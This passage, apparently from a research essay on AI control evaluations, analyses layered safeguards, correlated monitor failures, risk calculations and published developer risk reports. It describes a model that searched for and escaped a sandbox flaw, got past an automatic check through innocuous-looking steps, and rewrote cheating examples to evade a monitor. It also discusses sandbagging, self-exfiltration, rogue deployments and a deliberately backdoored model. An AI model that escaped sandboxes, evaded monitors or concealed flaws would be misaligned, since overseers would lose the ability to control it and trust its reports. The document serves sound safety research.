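The most direct measurement comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested safeguards that check an agent's actions before they run. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were AI models acting as judges. Of the 1,119 test actions, 560 were harmful enough that a safeguard should have blocked them.

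| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one of the two judges missed an action, the other missed it about half the time, which corresponds to a β of about 46 per cent in the beta-factor formula. The rules and the judge missed the same action about as often as they would if their failures were independent. This is encouraging for deployments that combine barriers with detection, since a fixed rule resembles a narrow barrier and a judge is a form of detection.

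Yang also counted the harmful actions that an extra safeguard caught after three judges had all missed them. Across the four possible groups of three judges, the rules caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22, if sending an action to a human for review counts as a miss. So adding a safeguard that works differently can help more than adding another good one of the same kind. But the added safeguard still has to be good at catching harmful actions. The rules missed 53 per cent of the harmful cases in a set of actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which they did not target.

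These results can't establish that rules and judges fail independently, and Yang does not claim that they do. The test also had no attacker who adapted to the safeguards. An agent that knew the rules could write several actions that matched none of them, then choose the one most likely to fool the judge. A control evaluation has to consider such an agent, and the joint miss rate could be much higher than 1.3 per cent against it.

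Safeguards may fail together partly because some cases are harder than others. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines several defences wrapped around one model and attributes 71 per cent of the association between their failures to how hard it is to draw each forbidden behaviour out of the undefended model. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty range from 32 to 62 per cent, depending on the method. If hard cases are the main reason, replacing one judge with another company's may not help much, and Yang found no clear advantage from doing so.

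### How much depends on limited covert capability

Anthropic's April 2026 update on Mythos Preview is an example of detection depending on capability limits. Anthropic has moderate confidence that its monitoring would detect most of the six routes to harm, but only because the model seems unable to carry out complex covert tasks reliably. Anthropic also concedes that its mitigations rely "to a significant extent on security by obscurity".

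The barriers partly depend on the same limitation. Anthropic acknowledges that its sandboxes are sometimes misconfigured in ways that an attacker as competent as Mythos Preview could exploit. It increasingly uses Mythos Preview to look for these weaknesses, and for this reason thinks the model would be somewhat likely to fail if it tried to break out. But this search works only if the model reports the flaws it finds. If a model could convincingly pretend to find none, its developer could believe a sandbox was secure when it wasn't.

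Even propensity and safeguards are not fully separate. Anthropic assesses them separately and describes the evidence for them as often independent, but both assessments rely on the covert capability tests. A model that can't keep secrets would probably reveal a hidden goal during alignment testing and an attack to the monitors. If the model is better at secrecy than the tests suggest, both assessments are too optimistic.

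Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and that capabilities may change suddenly with scale. A sudden change would be especially dangerous because it could undermine several safeguards before anyone had retested them. Dung and Mai compared seven methods for training models to behave well and concluded that very high or abruptly rising capability could make most of them fail. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring, but it also treats capability as a shared cause of failure.

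### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which a model's greater persistence weakened both a barrier and a detection mechanism. The internal model was designed to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying.

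Once, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and submitted its results publicly. Another time, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. An automatic check blocked its first attempt, but the model then got past the check with a series of actions that each looked acceptable on its own.

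These were separate incidents, so they are not evidence that the barrier and the check would fail in the same attack. But both failed because of the same trait. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured the behaviour, so its evidence about the model was also out of date.

Persistence can make a model more likely to escape a sandbox without any gain in skill. If each attempt to find a gap has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, a model that gives up after five attempts escapes about 10 per cent of the time, while one that makes up to 200 attempts escapes about 98 per cent of the time.

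OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and gave users more ways to inspect what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

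This is a good example of how to respond, but the replay is modest evidence that the response worked, because OpenAI published no detection rates and tested the safeguards on the kinds of incident that had prompted them. Some of the missed actions were minor partly because they failed. In one, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out.

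Harm spread over many steps is best caught by monitoring whole sessions, but long sessions can make monitoring harder. Anthropic tested its current monitor on a small, difficult benchmark and measured its recall, the share of harmful transcripts it flagged, at 87 per cent. Recall fell to 63 per cent when 200,000 tokens of harmless work came first, and to 32 per cent when another 200,000 came afterwards. Anthropic considers this last test less like its real set-up, in which the monitor runs many times during a session. On a different set of transcripts, recall was 87 per cent whether 200,000 or 400,000 harmless tokens came first. Longer sessions therefore do not always reduce recall, but recall measured on short tasks may not hold for a model that works for days.

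### How the grounds strengthen one another

The dependence between grounds can also reduce the risk. A barrier that holds on most tries makes a model fail repeatedly, and a monitor can detect each failure.

Take the sandbox from the last example, with its 2 per cent chance of escape per try. Add a monitor that flags 30 per cent of tries, whether they succeed or not, and a company that shuts the agent down at the first flag. With no sandbox, this weak monitor would miss 70 per cent of thefts. With no monitor, a model that never gave up would eventually escape. Together, they let the model escape unnoticed with a probability of only

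(0.02 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.98 × 0.7) ≈ 4.5 per cent

The division accounts for any earlier tries that failed without being flagged. The two safeguards together are far better than either alone, but the benefit depends on the model's limits. If a more able model escapes on half its tries, the monitor has few failures to flag, and the same formula gives about 54 per cent. A blind spot in the monitor that covers every try would also remove most of the benefit.

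Anthropic makes this argument about theft of its models' weights. It expects a model to fail in at least some of its attempts, and monitoring to detect a failed attempt in time for staff to add further protection. It still rates these safeguards' contribution as weak. It also says its sandboxes and blocking classifiers make covert attempts harder, even if the model can get past one of them.

Delay helps in much the same way. If a daily review has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a theft in progress, a theft that takes an hour will probably go unnoticed. A data limit that stretches the theft to 18 days raises the chance of discovery to about 98 per cent, if the daily reviews are independent.

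A model can learn from a safeguard that blocks its actions, because each blocked attempt shows what the check recognises. OpenAI warns that a long-running model can learn an approval system's blind spots this way. A monitor that reads the record afterwards gives the model no such feedback. The feedback from blocking is a strong reason to stop a session after a few suspicious blocks instead of letting the agent search for a version of the action that passes.

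Trust in one ground can also weaken another. People tend to watch an environment less closely if they believe it is sealed. All four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) happened in evaluations that were supposed to be offline but were not, and the company's regular monitoring, which left out most evaluations, did not cover them.

### Do defenders improve as fast?

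The 15 per cent figure in the opening example applies only if the company changes nothing after it adopts the stronger model. The company could instead use that model, or a similar one, to build a better monitor and search the sandbox for flaws. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had improved containment and monitoring in response to its incidents, and OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards before restoring access to its long-running model.

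But the company has to do more than restore its old failure rates. If it gets the barrier and detection failure rates back to 10 per cent each against the new model, the risk is still 1 per cent, ten times the original figure, because the capability limitation is gone. To return to 0.1 per cent, it would need to reduce both rates to about 3.2 per cent. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in April, though without this calculation. It had improved its monitoring and considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but it rated the overall risk as higher than for previous models and concluded that it had to make faster progress on mitigations.

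Whether a better model helps the attacker or the defender more depends partly on how much feedback the attacker gets from the monitor. Anthropic tested its training monitor by having Mythos Preview rewrite examples of cheating that the monitor reliably caught, to make them harder to detect. With a single try, the model lowered detection rates by between 1 and 60 per cent, but every kind of cheating still triggered a severe alert. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40 per cent of them below the threshold for a severe alert. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically adversarial because the company does not train models against this monitor. A defender therefore gains an advantage by keeping the monitor's verdicts from the model, although leaked details or repeated blocking could reduce it.

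Automated testing can also miss flaws because, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues, similar models that write, defend and test software will share blind spots. The paper cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many of the versions failed in the same places. Shared blind spots matter most in code review and monitoring, where the reviewer may overlook the flaw that the agent introduced. They matter less when a model tests its own sandbox, because it probably can't find a gap as an attacker if it can't find it as a tester. The risk then is that the model finds a gap and doesn't report it, or that a later model finds one that this model missed.

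So far, the evidence suggests that safeguards have not kept pace with model capabilities. A new model saturated the public benchmark for container escapes within two months, and OpenAI's agents found a third flaw in its package service a day after testing resumed with repairs in place. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. This evidence does not cleanly compare attackers with defenders, because the benchmark's barriers did not improve between models and Anthropic's rating is a judgement that also covers propensity. Most of these events also happened before the two companies had finished strengthening their safeguards, so the balance may have shifted since.

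## How can an evaluator tell which ground produced a safe result?

If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the deployment may have a weak model and poor safeguards, or a strong model and good safeguards. The deployment with poor safeguards becomes dangerous as soon as the company installs a better model. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by recording where each attempt ended, or by ablation, which means removing safeguards to see how the result changes.

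### Recording where each attempt ended

The evaluator gives every attempt one of four endings:

- Inability: the model could not do some necessary step, although nothing prevented it.
- Barrier: the model could have done the task, but a restriction stopped it.
- Detection: the attempt got past the barrier, and a person or system noticed it and stopped it in time.
- Success: the harm happened. A theft that the monitor flags an hour after the files have left belongs here.

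Inability and barriers are the hardest grounds to tell apart. Suppose the software company's coding agent tries to connect to an outside machine, the sandbox refuses, and the agent gives up. The transcript doesn't show whether the agent would have completed the theft without the barrier, since it might have sent the wrong files. To find out, the evaluator can save the state of the test environment just before the refusal, allow the connection and let the agent continue. The evaluator should credit the barrier if the agent then completes the theft, and inability if it still fails. If the model succeeds only some of the time, the evaluator needs to run several such continuations.

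Refusals belong in none of the four groups. A refusal is evidence about an agent's propensity but not its ability, so the evaluator should discard the attempt and repeat it with a version of the agent that refuses less. Sandbagging, where the agent fails deliberately, is a worse problem because it can look just like inability in the record.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The company has its agent try 1,000 times to copy confidential files to an outside machine.

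| Ending | Attempts | Share of all attempts | Share of attempts that got this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | 940 | 94% | 940 of 1,000 (94%) |
| Barrier | 45 | 4.5% | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Detection | 14 | 1.4% | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Success | 1 | 0.1% | 1 of 15 (7%) |

The last column supplies the conditional rates that the chain rule needs:

60/1,000 × 15/60 × 1/15 = 1/1,000 = 0.1 per cent

Now the company considers a new model that can do the task in 600 of 1,000 attempts. If the barrier still stops three quarters of those 600 and the monitor still misses one in 15 of the rest, then 150 attempts get past the barrier and 10 succeed. The risk is 1 per cent, ten times higher than before.

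Assuming that the other two rates stay the same favors the company. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents pursued a second task alongside an assigned one while another model reviewed their actions. The reviewer's accuracy in catching them depended on the relative strength of the two models. A company that upgrades its agent but not its monitor therefore can't count on the old miss rate.

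Even if the rates stay the same, the figure of 1 per cent is uncertain, because the miss rate comes from a single miss in 15 attempts. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate is about 0.2 to 32 per cent. At a miss rate of 32 per cent, 48 of the 150 attempts would succeed, and the new model's risk would be about 5 per cent.

This calculation combines an upper limit for the monitor with a best estimate for the barrier, so a second check is useful. One of the 60 able attempts succeeded, and the exact upper limit for one in 60 is about 8.9 per cent. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 5.4 per cent, which is close to the first result. Multiplying the barrier's own upper limit (38 per cent) by the monitor's, which gives 7.3 per cent, would be a mistake because both safeguards are unlikely to be that bad at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds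 when an analyst combines such bounds.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that cautious upper bounds may even be counterproductive in later calculations. They write that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and recommend using all the available information. If the evaluator starts by treating every miss rate as equally likely, the expected miss rate after one miss in 15 is 2/17, or about 12 per cent, which puts the new model's risk at about 1.8 per cent. An evaluator who had tested similar monitors before could start from a better assumption. A candid summary of this data set would give a best guess of 1 to 2 per cent, with the warning that the data do not exclude 5 per cent.

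### Why the later safeguards go almost untested

Of the thousand attempts, only 60 tested the barrier against an agent that could have finished the job, and only 15 tested the monitor against one. A weak attacker fails before it reaches the later safeguards, so the weaker the attacker, the less the evaluator learns about them. If the agent had been able to finish the job in only 10 attempts, two or three would have reached the monitor, and the most likely result would have been no successes. The evaluator would then have a better total but weaker evidence about the monitor.

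The company could run more attempts, but since 1.5 per cent of them get past the barrier, it would need about 20,000 to test the monitor 300 times. Other methods would take fewer resources.

One option is to have a more able attacker play the part of the agent, such as a stronger model, a version trained for the task or a team of human experts. Suppose this substitute is capable of the attack in 600 attempts, and the monitor misses 10 of the 150 that reach it. The miss rate is still one in 15, but its upper limit drops from 32 to about 12 per cent. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators testing for human misuse can give themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as models without safety training. They add that this works only while the model's weights are secure, since anyone who stole them would have the same advantages.

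A substitute attacker's skills can differ from those of the model it stands in for. In METR's exercise at Anthropic, a human tester found a strategy that the monitor almost never flagged, while the monitor caught nearly all the attacks that models wrote. Pooling these results would give an average detection rate that is inaccurate for both the tester and the models.

The evaluator can also help the attacker past the early steps, for example by giving the agent the credentials it would otherwise have to find, or by starting it outside the sandbox. Every attempt then tests the safeguard in question. Anthropic does something similar for barriers when it assigns unreleased models to escape from the software that runs its virtual machines. Escaping is the whole task, so no attempt fails because the model can't find the files. The method is less accurate for monitors, because a monitor that reads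 the whole session might have noticed the agent hunting for credentials, and skipping the hunt removes that clue. The test may therefore underestimate the monitor's recall, which is safer than overestimating it.

Testing the monitor alone may not require a live attacker. Staff can plant records of staged misbehaviour in ordinary traffic and note whether the monitor flags each one, whether it reaches a person, what that person does and how long each step takes. This is the only one of the three remedies that routinely tests the human part of the system. Reviewers shouldn't know which records are planted, or they may read more carefully than usual. Anthropic ran a small test with five planted transcripts, but did no end-to-end red-teaming with transcripts written to evade the system.

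Anthropic has also tested its safeguards against a deliberately misaligned model. Researchers trained the model to put bugs into code only after several sessions had used the same memory file. An alignment audit, which examines a model for misbehaviour, did not find the problem, although audits had succeeded in all three earlier exercises. Monitoring did catch the harmful behaviour, so recording the result only as "detected" would have hidden the audit's failure. The researchers had not trained the model to conceal its behaviour, so catching it is weak evidence that monitoring would catch a model that tries to hide.

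### The rule of three

How many test cases are enough? Suppose the monitor catches every one of *n* planted cases. If its true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If there are no misses in n trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the miss rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The bound is therefore 1 per cent after 300 trials and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. The same rule applies to successful attacks on a whole deployment. It is an approximation, and with 10 trials it gives 30 per cent where the exact bound is 26 per cent.

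Doctors have used the rule for decades. The version in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder aimed at surgeons, comes from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Surgeons who see no complications in a series of operations should work out how high the complication rate could still be, rather than conclude that the technique is safe.

A "95 per cent" upper limit can be one-sided or two-sided. The rule of three is one-sided and leaves a 5 per cent chance of setting the limit too low. The earlier limit of 32 per cent is the top of a two-sided interval, which leaves only a 2.5 per cent chance of that error. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that the company's statistics program, Prism, keeps the 2.5 per cent even when there are no events, so its "95 per cent" interval gives 97.5 per cent confidence. For 300 trials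 without a miss, that raises the limit from 1 to about 1.2 per cent. For one miss in 15, using a one-sided limit would lower it from 32 to 28 per cent, and the new model's risk in the worked example would fall from 4.8 to 4.2 per cent. Evaluators should state which kind they use, though the choice matters much less than the sampling.

The bound covers only the kinds of attempt in the sample. If all 300 attempts try to send files through the network, the bound does not apply to attempts to persuade an employee to send them. Barnett and Thiergart write that a model that answers 60 per cent of the questions in a standard test should do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real-world tasks do not come from that set. Clymer and colleagues worry that inputs too rare to appear in an evaluation may still occur in deployment.

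A misaligned model makes this worse because it can choose its strategy. Suppose one attack strategy in 500 works every time. An evaluator who tries 300 strategies at random has about a 55 per cent chance of finding none that work, and would then report an upper bound of 1 per cent on the attack success rate. That bound is correct for strategies chosen at random, but a model that knows the working strategy will use it and succeed.

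Repetition can also inflate *n*. If the red team ran ten strategies 30 times each, the 300 trials are good evidence about those ten strategies. But when the question is whether an eleventh would work, *n* is 10 and the bound is 26 per cent. METR's exercise at Anthropic counted the human tester's medium-effort attacks by strategy, which is fairer even though the numbers look less impressive.

### Removing safeguards on purpose

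In an ablation, the evaluator repeats the test without one safeguard and keeps everything else the same. If many more attempts succeed, the deployment depended on that safeguard. The evaluator has to run the test in a replica of the deployment, inside a second, intact sandbox. The incidents of July 2026 happened during tests in which developers had deliberately switched some safeguards off.

When either of two safeguards is enough on its own, an evaluator can show that they matter only by removing both. Suppose the company has a barrier with no gaps and a monitor that stops every theft in time. If the evaluator removes only one of them, the other still stops every attempt, and a careless reader might conclude that the company needs neither. If the evaluator removes both, every competent attempt succeeds.

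Ten safeguards form 45 pairs and can be switched on or off in 1,024 combinations. Evaluators can't test them all, so they should start with the safeguards that one event could disable together. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting intended only for internal use switched off the blocking of dangerous content for about 50,000 contractors, along with the logging of flagged content. That case concerned misuse by people, but the same lesson applies to control evaluations. An evaluator who had removed only the blocking would have wrongly assumed that reviewers could still find the flagged chats later.

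For the invented data set, an evaluator can predict the ablation results from the stage-by-stage record, if the conditional rates hold. The right-hand column also removes the capability limitation by assuming a substitute attacker that is always capable.

| Safeguard removed | Success rate, ordinary agent | Success rate, attacker that is always able |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Barrier | 0.4% | 6.7% |
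| Monitor | 1.5% | 25% |
| Both | 6% | 100% |

The barrier stopped 45 attempts and the monitor only 14, yet losing the monitor would be much worse. The barrier's count is higher because it acts first. Without it, all 60 able attempts would reach the monitor, which would stop about 56 of them. A ground's importance therefore depends on the fraction of attempts it lets through, not the number it stops. The barrier lets through a quarter of the able attempts, so losing it would multiply the risk by 4. The monitor lets through one fifteenth of those that reach it, so losing it would multiply the risk by 15. Losing the capability limitation would multiply the risk by about 17.

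By these figures, the capability limitation is the main ground by a small margin. The comparison again depends on the single miss. Losing the monitor triples the risk if its true miss rate is 32 per cent, but multiplies the risk by 100 if the rate is 1 per cent, which would make the monitor the main ground by a wide margin.

Evaluators still need to run the ablations because the predictions could be wrong. The 45 blocked attempts may be easier or harder for the monitor to catch than the 15 that got past the barrier. With the barrier gone, the attacker may also switch to a shorter route that leaves fewer traces, so the red team should be free to plan new attacks for each set-up. An evaluator who replays the old attacks will probably underestimate the loss.

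The weak attacker also makes it hard to tell whether the barrier has any effect. In the table, the ordinary agent's expected successes are one with the barrier and four without it, in 1,000 attempts each. Even if the barrier did nothing, five successes would split at least that unevenly about 38 per cent of the time. With the always-able attacker, the expected counts are 17 and 67, and chance would be very unlikely to produce a difference that large.

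The run without either safeguard is also the test that an inability argument requires. In the example, 60 attempts would succeed in that run, so the company cannot make an inability argument for this agent, even if the full deployment looks safe.

Developers publish little evidence that shows which ground produced a safe result. Anthropic removed discussion of the harmful goal from a model's reasoning and found that its monitor did just as well, but this test took away one of the monitor's clues and left every safeguard in place.

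### Can credit be divided among safeguards?

A sceptic can object that the question is confused, because when safeguards interact there may be no fact about how much of the safety each one provides. In the invented data set, the risk is 6 per cent with neither the barrier nor the monitor and 0.1 per cent with both, so together they remove 5.9 percentage points. If the company adds the barrier first, the barrier removes 4.5 points and the monitor 1.4. If it adds the monitor first, the monitor removes 5.6 points and the barrier only 0.3. The same barrier therefore accounts for most of the reduction or almost none of it, depending only on the order in which the safeguards are added.

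Game theorists conventionally handle such problems with the Shapley value, which averages each safeguard's contribution over every possible order of adding them. By this method, the barrier contributes 2.4 points and the monitor 3.5. These shares add up to the total, and the method treats both safeguards alike, but the average doesn't correspond to anything the company might do.

The objection is right about shares of credit. It does much less damage to the evaluation, because a company deciding what to do next doesn't need shares. It needs to know how the risk would respond to a particular change:

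- If an administrator opens a connection that removes the barrier, the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent.
- If staff stop reading the alerts, it rises to 1.5 per cent.
- If the company installs the model that is able 60 per cent of the time, it rises to 1 per cent.
- If the company installs that model and opens the connection, it rises to 4 per cent.

How much the risk would rise if one ground were lost depends on what else is in place. That is acceptable here because the company also makes its decision with particular safeguards in place. The main ground is likewise defined as the one whose loss would raise the risk most, so two grounds can both be indispensable, and the evaluator doesn't have to divide credit for the safe result between them. A sensitivity estimate is still unreliable if it rests on one miss in 15, or on rates that change along with the model.

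Evaluators can answer this question without assigning a percentage to each ground. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence into means (roughly capability), motive (roughly propensity) and opportunity (barriers and detection together). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. Because capability was the limit, METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months as capabilities advanced. A developer can act on that forecast without knowing what share of the safety came from the agents' limits.

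## What do published risk assessments actually rest on?

A control evaluation starts from a model that is already trying to cause harm, so it has no counterpart to METR's category of motive. Developers do include motive in their published risk assessments, because they are estimating how much harm their models will cause, and that depends partly on how likely the models are to try. A developer's conclusion can therefore be correct even if its safeguards would fail a control evaluation. To judge the safeguards, a reader has to set aside the claims about how likely the models are to try to cause harm and assess the rest of the argument.

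### The reports on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) present the company's first sabotage risk assessment, which covers Claude Opus 4 as people used it in summer 2025. They are moderately confident that the model has no consistent dangerous goals and that it can't reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. They consider these reassuring but not sufficient, so they also examine each main route to harm separately. They conclude that the risk of the model contributing significantly to a later catastrophe is very low but not negligible.

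Published risk assessments rest mainly on limits to what the model can do. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 often failed at tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, and that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. Monitoring and security played a smaller part in the argument.

No decision depended on this report. Opus 4 had not reached the capability threshold at which Anthropic's policy would require such an argument, so Anthropic described the report as not "load-bearing". Bowman and colleagues call it a risk report because they set out only to estimate the level of risk, whereas a safety case argues that the risk is below a level fixed in advance. Their approach is more candid than forcing the evidence to meet a target, but it leaves readers with no standard by which the report could have failed.

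For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic made four claims:

1. Its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals, meaning goals that the model pursues consistently across many situations.
2. Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
4. Its limits in hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards.

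The first two claims are about propensity and the last two are about capability. The third also supports the second, because an assessment that finds no dangerous goals is weak evidence if the model could have faked the result. The main ground is therefore again a capability limitation, which makes an attack likely to fail and makes the evidence against dangerous goals believable. Anthropic does not argue in any of the four claims that its safeguards would stop a model without these limits.

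Part of the evidence for the first claim is that Opus 4.5, which had similar training and capabilities, had been in wide use without warning signs. Anthropic stresses that this argument doesn't extend to all its future models. The company also asked Opus 4.5 to score every reinforcement learning environment from 0 to 100 for how strongly it might reward the pursuit of power. Apart from a few environments where the grader failed to run, none scored above 18. This is a useful check on thousands of details no person would read, but it relies on one Claude model to judge the training of the next.

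### Where METR agreed, and where it didn't

METR reviewed both reports with access to unredacted text. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also had internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. It agreed with the report's overall conclusion and with Anthropic's low estimate for each of nine pathways. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic fixed some of them, and the final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues.

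The most important disagreement was about whether Opus 4 could hide its reasoning. Anthropic had argued that it couldn't do so on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might never need to write down simple thoughts, such as noticing a test or favouring a misaligned goal, and called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. The objection weakens the propensity argument more than the capability argument, because a model could be misaligned without writing anything suspicious and still be unable to plan a long attack without writing out its reasoning. METR thought instinctual misaligned reasoning was unlikely in Opus 4 and only slightly reduced its confidence.

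METR's smaller objections were mostly about capability. Anthropic had cited Opus 4's weakness against malicious prompts as a sign of unreliability, but METR considered that weakness almost irrelevant to how well the model handles complex tasks. METR also thought that very expensive scaffolding, such as a vote over 1,000 samples, might make Opus 4 reliable on software tasks of an hour or more, though it doubted that this would make the model dangerous. Anthropic had also argued that a misaligned model would gain little from sandbagging, because people would trust a seemingly weak model with less. METR disagreed because a model might hide its ability while it waited for a better opportunity, or to mislead researchers about the trend in capability.

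METR also asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, which is close to asking what the assessment mainly rests on. The aim was for readers to know which result would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently.

In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it found several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly doubted whether the alignment assessment was sensitive enough. Opus 4.6 may have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and METR knew of some minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed, which suggested that it had missed others. METR recommended deeper study of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a reader would overlook.

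METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic demonstration of new abilities. So part of the agreement came from evidence outside Anthropic's argument. How much such evidence is worth depends on what kind of danger is in question. Let *d* be the probability, before release, that the model has a dangerous tendency, and *r* the probability that a model with this tendency would have revealed it by now. If nothing has happened,

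P(dangerous, given no incident) = d(1 − r) / [d(1 − r) + (1 − d)]

If the prior probability that a model has some tendency (*d*) is 5 per cent, the effect of a few weeks without seeing it depends on how likely it was to show in that time (*r*). For a tendency that shows itself often and clumsily, *r* might be 80 per cent, and the probability falls to about 1 per cent. For one that appears only at a rare, valuable opportunity, *r* might be 10 per cent, and the probability falls only to about 4.5 per cent. Public use is better evidence about capability than about tendencies, because many people are trying to get as much as they can from the model.

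This reassurance also comes too late to support the decision to release a model, and it is never available for some models. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a small group of customers. Its more capable Model 2 is for internal use only, and Axios reports that the company has no plan to release it.

### Mythos Preview's six pathways

In its April 2026 update, Anthropic separately assessed whether Mythos Preview would attempt harm and whether an attempt would succeed. It then listed the factors that make each pathway unlikely to cause major harm and rated how much each factor contributes.

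| Pathway | Factors about propensity | Other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging: many small deliberate failures in safety research | Likely lack of propensity: moderate. Training that discourages poor work: weak | Limited trust in the model's work: moderate. Monitoring: weak |
| Targeted undermining: a few well-chosen bugs or altered experiments | Likely lack of propensity: moderate | Monitoring: moderate. Limited trust in the model's work: weak |
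| Code backdoors that later models could find and use | Likely lack of propensity: moderate | Monitoring: moderate. Other security infrastructure: moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Likely lack of propensity: moderate | Data review and monitoring: weak. Better safeguards in future: weak |
| Self-exfiltration: copying model weights out and operating independently | Lack of propensity: moderate | Limited stakes: moderate. Monitoring of internal use: weak. Weight security and blocking: weak |
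| Rogue internal deployment: a lasting, unmonitored copy on Anthropic's own systems | Likely lack of propensity: weak. Lack of propensity to use it for harm: moderate | Monitoring: weak. Oversight of computing use: weak |

Anthropic rates 11 of the 21 factors as moderate, 10 as weak and none as strong. Every pathway has at least one moderate factor that concerns propensity, but monitoring is rated moderate on only two pathways.

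The ratings for monitoring depend mostly on whether a single success is enough to cause serious harm. Targeted sabotage of research is usually reversible, so Anthropic needs to catch only a small share of attempts, after which it can search for the rest. A rogue deployment, however, can be serious after one successful launch. Diffuse sandbagging is hard to monitor because each act looks like an ordinary mistake and may need no written reasoning. Poisoned data could escape filtering because Anthropic filters much, but not all, of its training data, and a model might tamper with a small part of a dataset after the filter has run.

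A control evaluation would disregard the propensity factors in the middle column. That would leave only weak factors against poisoned data and rogue deployments, and one of those for poisoned data is the hope that Anthropic's future safeguards will catch what today's miss. As an illustration, if a moderate factor cut the risk tenfold, a weak one halved it, and the factors were independent, all of them together would reduce the risk from code backdoors 1,000-fold, or 100-fold without propensity. (Anthropic gives no such numbers.) For poisoned data, removing propensity would lower the reduction from 40-fold to 4-fold, and for a rogue deployment from 80-fold to 4-fold.

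Two of the remaining moderate ratings, "limited trust" and "limited stakes", depend at least partly on limits to the model's capabilities. "Limited trust" means that people check the model's research because it isn't reliable enough to go unchecked. The checking is a form of detection, but it happens because of a capability limit, and Anthropic expects this factor to weaken as models improve. "Limited stakes" means that even an escaped model could probably do little. Anthropic thinks that running an independent operation without being discovered would be near or beyond Mythos Preview's limits. It adds that catching the model in an escape would arguably reduce future risk more than a successful escape would increase it. That argument seems too optimistic a basis for rating a safeguard, because it depends on the model being caught.

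Anthropic argues for low propensity by elimination. Its alignment assessment found no hidden dangerous goals, so either Mythos Preview has none, it concealed them, or the assessment never created the conditions in which they appear. Anthropic considers concealment unlikely because the model has limited covert capability. It can't rule out that the assessment missed the right conditions, but the assessment included real internal work, which probably offered opportunities for all six pathways. Anthropic is moderately confident that the model would not attempt any of them, though less confident than it was for earlier models.

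So the covert-capability tests support the claims in the propensity column as well as those in the monitoring column. If Mythos Preview turned out to be good at acting covertly, the risk would rise more than if any one monitor or network restriction failed. By that measure, the assessment still rests mainly on a limit to what the model can do, although Anthropic had by then largely stopped claiming that the model couldn't do the harmful tasks at all.

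Lack of propensity received a weak rating only for rogue deployments, because even without a hidden goal, a model might start an unauthorised copy of itself to escape a usage limit and finish its assignment. Mythos Preview sometimes ignored instructions and ordinary norms to get past a technical obstacle. Anthropic found no sign of a hidden goal behind this, and saw the model being dishonest about such actions, or trying to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002 per cent of its outputs.

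### What changed by August

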